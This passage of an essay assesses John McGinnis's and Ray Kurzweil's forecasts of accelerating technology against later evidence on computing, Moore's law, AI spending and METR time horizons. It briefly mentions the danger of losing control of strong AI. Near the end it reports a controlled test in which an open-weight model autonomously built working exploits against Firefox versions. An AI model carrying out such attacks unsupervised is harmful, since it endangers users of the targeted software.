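McGinnis also wanted Congress to create a prize fund and let OMB decide how to spend it. He thought prizes worked better than direct subsidies when officials could not easily judge the quality of research, and that acceleration would make this difficulty more common by opening up more ways to solve a problem. Prizes also had a political advantage, because energy companies would fight a tax on emissions but few people would organise against a prize for removing them from the air. A prize for removing a specified amount of carbon has a clear end point, which McGinnis had found missing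 for friendly AI.

McGinnis added that voters may think differently about fairness between generations if technology makes the next generation much richer. Critics of Social Security, the US public pension system, complain that it takes money from young people with few assets and gives it to the old. That complaint is weaker if the young will end up far wealthier than their parents. This argument depends on rapid income growth, which computing power alone does not guarantee.

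### "I am not endorsing these predictions"

McGinnis made his clearest statement about Kurzweil in a post for Law & Liberty, *Technologists Need to Consider the Political Disruptions Ahead*. He wrote it soon after Bill Gates had expressed concern about strong AI, which dates it to about early 2015. He quoted a list of Kurzweil's predictions:

- By the late 2010s, a computer with roughly the capacity of a human brain would cost about $1,000.
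- In the 2020s, most diseases would disappear, self-driving cars would begin to take over the roads, and machines would begin to pass the Turing test by holding a conversation that people could not tell from a human's.
- By the end of the 2030s, people would be able to upload their minds to computers.
- In the 2040s, machine intelligence would be a billion times more capable than human intelligence.

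McGinnis wrote that he was "not endorsing these predictions", though he thought Kurzweil had "a decent track record". He argued that there would be "a bumpy ride" even if the predictions took two or three times as long to come true. A prediction for 2045 would then come true between about 2075 and 2105.

McGinnis expected three kinds of disruption. New technology could be dangerous in itself, as strong AI would be if people lost control of it. It could also disrupt life in the United States. Self-driving cars might put three million drivers out of work, and longer lives would strain Social Security. Abroad, technology could unsettle societies that had not yet adjusted to industrialisation and give terrorists access to new weapons.

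A slower timetable would weaken the second of these concerns more than McGinnis allowed. If self-driving cars replaced three million drivers in ten years, many would lose their jobs in mid-career. Over thirty years, many would retire anyway, and fewer young people would take up the work. The danger from strong AI or a new weapon depends less on the timetable. Either could be just as destructive if it arrived later, although people would have longer to prepare.

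In October 2016, McGinnis discussed Kurzweil's predictions on a Legal Talk Network podcast with Larry Birnbaum, a computer scientist at Northwestern. Birnbaum had once thought Kurzweil was "full of it" but had decided he was probably right, except perhaps about the timing. As Birnbaum remembered it, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that a computer would be world chess champion by 1970. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 37 years after the prediction instead of ten. That was a bigger error than McGinnis had allowed for in Kurzweil's forecasts.

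McGinnis agreed that the dates were uncertain but said he could see acceleration. He compared Deep Blue, which could do little except play chess, with Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and became the basis of an entire IBM division. He thought Watson showed that software and connections between computers were improving along with hardware. This made his argument less vulnerable to Birnbaum's warning, later in the conversation, that Moore's law seemed to be slowing. But two machines built fourteen years apart are weak evidence of acceleration.

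McGinnis also said that society would feel the acceleration in every part of life, including law, well before any singularity. In his own profession, though, he expected "a long evolution". He expected computers to start with simple briefs and first drafts, but not to write a very high-level brief any time soon. He thought people would keep an advantage in predicting how others would behave and in forming emotional bonds with clients.

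His main criticism in the interview was that Kurzweil and similar writers were "not too worried about the regulatory environment", although bad rules could stop the benefits of technology from reaching most people. His example was the Food and Drug Administration, which requires very large trials even though many new drugs will be tailored to individual patients. He wanted regulators to rely more on general scientific knowledge of how drugs work. He blamed the delay partly on lawyers' respect for precedent, which he thought had been a much better guide in 1500 or 1700, when the world changed more slowly.

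## Is the premise of acceleration sound, and how have the forecasts fared?

Critics of the idea that progress is accelerating have mostly written about Kurzweil or the singularity in general, not about McGinnis. Their objections apply to McGinnis's argument only where he shares Kurzweil's premises.

### Does complexity slow progress down?

In 2011, Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress, because the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to make each further advance.

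AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, because researchers had barely begun to understand it.

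Kurzweil answered within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only the 2001 essay. On complexity, he argued that the brain cannot contain more design information than the genome, which comes to about 50 million bytes after compression. That limit applies to how much information a complete design would need, but it doesn't show how long scientists would take to work out what the information does, since even a short computer program can be very hard to understand.

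Events since then have gone against both sides. Developers built the leading AI systems of 2026 without a detailed understanding of the brain, so the brake on neuroscience did not hold them back. But they also didn't copy the brain's design, which Kurzweil had called the "most compelling scenario" for producing the software. They trained large networks on huge amounts of data instead. As Carlsmith (2020) explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, training turns computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to write. McGinnis did not commit to any route to the software, so this dispute does little to weaken his essay.

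### The rising cost of progress

A second objection does affect him. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. He points out that rapid growth often levels off. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. For Moore's law, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law by devoting far more people and money to research.

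These figures conflict with an assumption in Kurzweil's mathematical model of the law of accelerating returns. In the model, computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to knowledge about building computers (W), and new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

The solution is exponential growth at the rate ab. Kurzweil then adds expenditure (N), which makes the growth rate abN, so growth speeds up as N rises. But he treats b, the knowledge gained from a given amount of computing, as a constant. If research becomes less productive, b falls. An eighteenfold drop in research productivity over 43 years means that research effort had to rise by about 7 per cent a year just to keep chips improving at a steady rate. Rising expenditure then produces only ordinary exponential growth, and growth slows if spending stops rising.

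Chip designers got the better tools that Kurzweil's law relies on, but they still needed more researchers. McGinnis's prediction that a new technique would replace silicon therefore also depends on somebody paying the growing cost of finding it.

### Readings of history

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disagreements about the future of AI are often more about history than about the technology. They distinguish "strong transformationalists", who think AI will inevitably transform society, from "weak" ones, who think it likely. Kurzweil is their main example of the strong view, because he extends his law back to the beginning of the universe and calls the singularity humanity's destiny.

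They also describe a much earlier forecast of the same kind. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal output was doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. McGinnis also cites Adams, but only for the idea that the steam engine symbolized the nineteenth century.

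McGinnis belongs with the weak transformationalists, since he says only that strong AI is "quite plausible". Fisher and Severini's criticism still applies to his history of farming, industry and the post-industrial age. Someone who chose different milestones could find a different pattern, and three stages are too few to establish a rate. Fisher and Severini add that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to achieve it first. This complicates McGinnis's claim that states cannot give up AI because their rivals won't, since forecasts like the ones he repeats may help drive the rivalry.

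Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon make a case for preparation that does not depend on these forecasts. They worked at the Singularity Institute, McGinnis's source on friendly AI, and wrote a chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. They do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that technological trends are exponential, or even that AI progress will speed up. They argue instead that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. Such an AI could copy itself, run on more hardware and edit its own software, so it might soon far surpass people, with enormous consequences for good or ill.

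This argument supports most of what McGinnis wanted, but "before 2100" is too vague to help a government much in deciding how much to spend in a particular decade. The government needs forecasts with more specific dates for that, and McGinnis borrowed three that can now be compared with events.

### Hardware parity between 2025 and 2030

McGinnis expected "a computer" to match the capacity of a human brain between 2025 and 2030, a forecast he based on Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough for any task the brain can perform, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at under 10 per cent. Kurzweil's figure falls between these two, but they differ by a factor of a million.

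Carlsmith also doubts that "equivalent to the brain" has a single meaning. He compares asking how much computing power is equivalent to the brain with asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. An engineer can say how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge across the river, but that number need not describe the steel bridge.

If any computer counts, the forecast came true very early. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in November 2011, about a year and a half after McGinnis published the essay. By 2020, Fugaku, a supercomputer costing about $1 billion, was forty times faster. In mid-2026, the largest AI data centre known to the research group Epoch AI had the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at the precision common in AI, so the site reaches about 7 × 10²⁰, close to the top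 of Carlsmith's range.

Kurzweil himself gave 2025 as the date for personal computers, and on that reading the forecast failed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2025 at about $2,000, twice Kurzweil's price of $1,000. It performs around 10¹⁴ standard calculations per second, roughly a hundredth of his figure, and several times more at lower precision.

Parity was also a poor guide to when capable AI would arrive, because training a system takes far more computation than running it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model released by Elon Musk's xAI in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. A computer matching Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity would need almost 1,600 years to do them.

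### Moore's law until 2029

McGinnis relied on Intel's projection that Moore's law would continue until at least 2029. Chip makers still fit more transistors on a chip every few years, but each doubling takes longer. Pat Gelsinger, the executive behind the projection, had become Intel's chief executive by 2023, when he said the doubling time was closer to three years. Nvidia's products show the same pace. Its V100 chip of 2017 had 21 billion transistors, and each of the two chips joined together in its B200 of 2024 has 104 billion on a similar area. That is a fivefold increase in seven years, while doubling every two years would have produced an elevenfold increase.

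Density is therefore still growing exponentially, but not at the rate McGinnis gave. Kurzweil's prediction that Moore's law would end by 2019 was more accurate, but three-dimensional molecular circuits have not replaced silicon as he expected.

### Where the extra computing power came from

AI companies have increased their computing power much faster than chip density alone would allow. The table compares several measures. The figure for performance per dollar follows from the two supercomputer trends beside it.

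| What is growing | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Transistors on one large Nvidia chip, 2017–2024 | 3 years |
| Performance per dollar of leading AI supercomputers | 2.4 years |
| Cost of leading AI supercomputers | 13 months |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 9 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 9 months |

Epoch AI's estimate for quarterly sales, published in October 2026, counts the combined computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter, so it rises when customers buy more chips as well as when the chips improve. Sales grew about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If Kurzweil's second feedback loop had been operating, the growth rate would have risen.

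Spending explains much of the growth. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Three more years of fourfold growth would take its annual spending from about $40 billion to more than $2.5 trillion, so spending cannot keep growing this fast for long.

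Parallel hardware is another source of growth. AI chips carry out thousands of calculations at once, and data centres link many thousands of chips to work on the same problem. According to the newsletter Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips rose 1.6-fold a year, and better chips contributed another factor of about 1.6. Newer designs can also help more than their raw speed suggests. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

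Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a task. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Performance per dollar in leading supercomputers rises by only about a third a year, so even a ninefold fall must come mostly from more efficient models, better ways of running them and lower profit margins.

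McGinnis's forecast that computers would become a million times more powerful by 2040 requires growth of 58 per cent a year. Total AI computing power is growing much faster than that, while computing power per dollar is growing more slowly. The total matters more to a government facing new technology over the next few years, but computing power per dollar matters more over thirty years because no company can keep multiplying its spending for that long.

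### Testable hypotheses by 2020

McGinnis wrote that computers were expected to generate testable hypotheses by 2020, citing a 2006 article in *Nature* by the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton. This had already happened in the natural sciences. In 2009, Ross King and colleagues described a robot called Adam that proposed which yeast genes were responsible for certain enzymes and ran experiments to test its proposals.

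McGinnis mainly wanted hypotheses about society, which would help officials predict the effects of a policy, but those took longer. In 2024, Benjamin Manning and colleagues used language models to propose hypotheses about situations such as negotiations and bail hearings, and to test them on simulated people. Such tests cost little to run, but they can only show how a language model predicts people will behave. The forecast was therefore right for narrow scientific questions but too early for questions about society.

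### How long a task can AI complete?

None of these forecasts measures how capable AI has become. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, though it may finish them much faster.

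METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, but this doesn't mean that machines become eight times more intelligent each year, because a task that takes a person twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard.

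The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is much less clear whether the trend carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also did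 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

McGinnis's claim that strong AI was plausible looks much stronger in 2026 than it did in 2010. But the fastest measured progress is on tasks whose answers a computer can check, while he hoped AI would help with policy questions, where people often disagree about what a good answer is.

### Can people do AI research in a garage?

McGinnis argued that nobody could verify a ban on AI research because it "can be done in a garage", but this is no longer true of research on the most capable systems. The data centre that Anthropic and Amazon use at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100 chips and an electrical capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, and it cost $35 billion. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Inspectors could easily find buildings this large,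 and most of them are in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

The claim holds up better for people who use or adapt a system that someone else trained. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, attacked six versions of the Firefox browser without human help. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired, and built working attacks for about $1,000 per version, which a small group could afford.

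A treaty could therefore restrict the training of new frontier models far more easily than McGinnis thought, at least while training needs so much hardware. The restrictions would have to apply before a developer published the weights, because inspectors could not recover every copy afterwards. Falling costs also support McGinnis's view, since a small laboratory may soon be able to afford a capability that only a large company can afford now.

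### One fast field or a general law?

If the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil estimated in 2001, it should be more than five times as fast in 2026. There is no agreed way to measure the overall rate, and AI's rapid progress is a poor guide to it because AI is an exception. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology in history. Thorstad's figures on drugs are evidence against a general acceleration, and he reports a similar problem in farming. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed.

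Kurzweil's idea of self-reinforcing progress has more support within AI itself. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Even if so, a single doubling does not show that the pace will keep rising.

McGinnis's narrower claim, that computing speeds up the fields that use it, could still prove correct. Biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This indicates how widely they have adopted AI, but not how much more they discover with it. If AI is making medical research more productive, the number of new drugs per billion dollars spent should begin to rise, though that will take years to see because each drug must still go through clinical trials.
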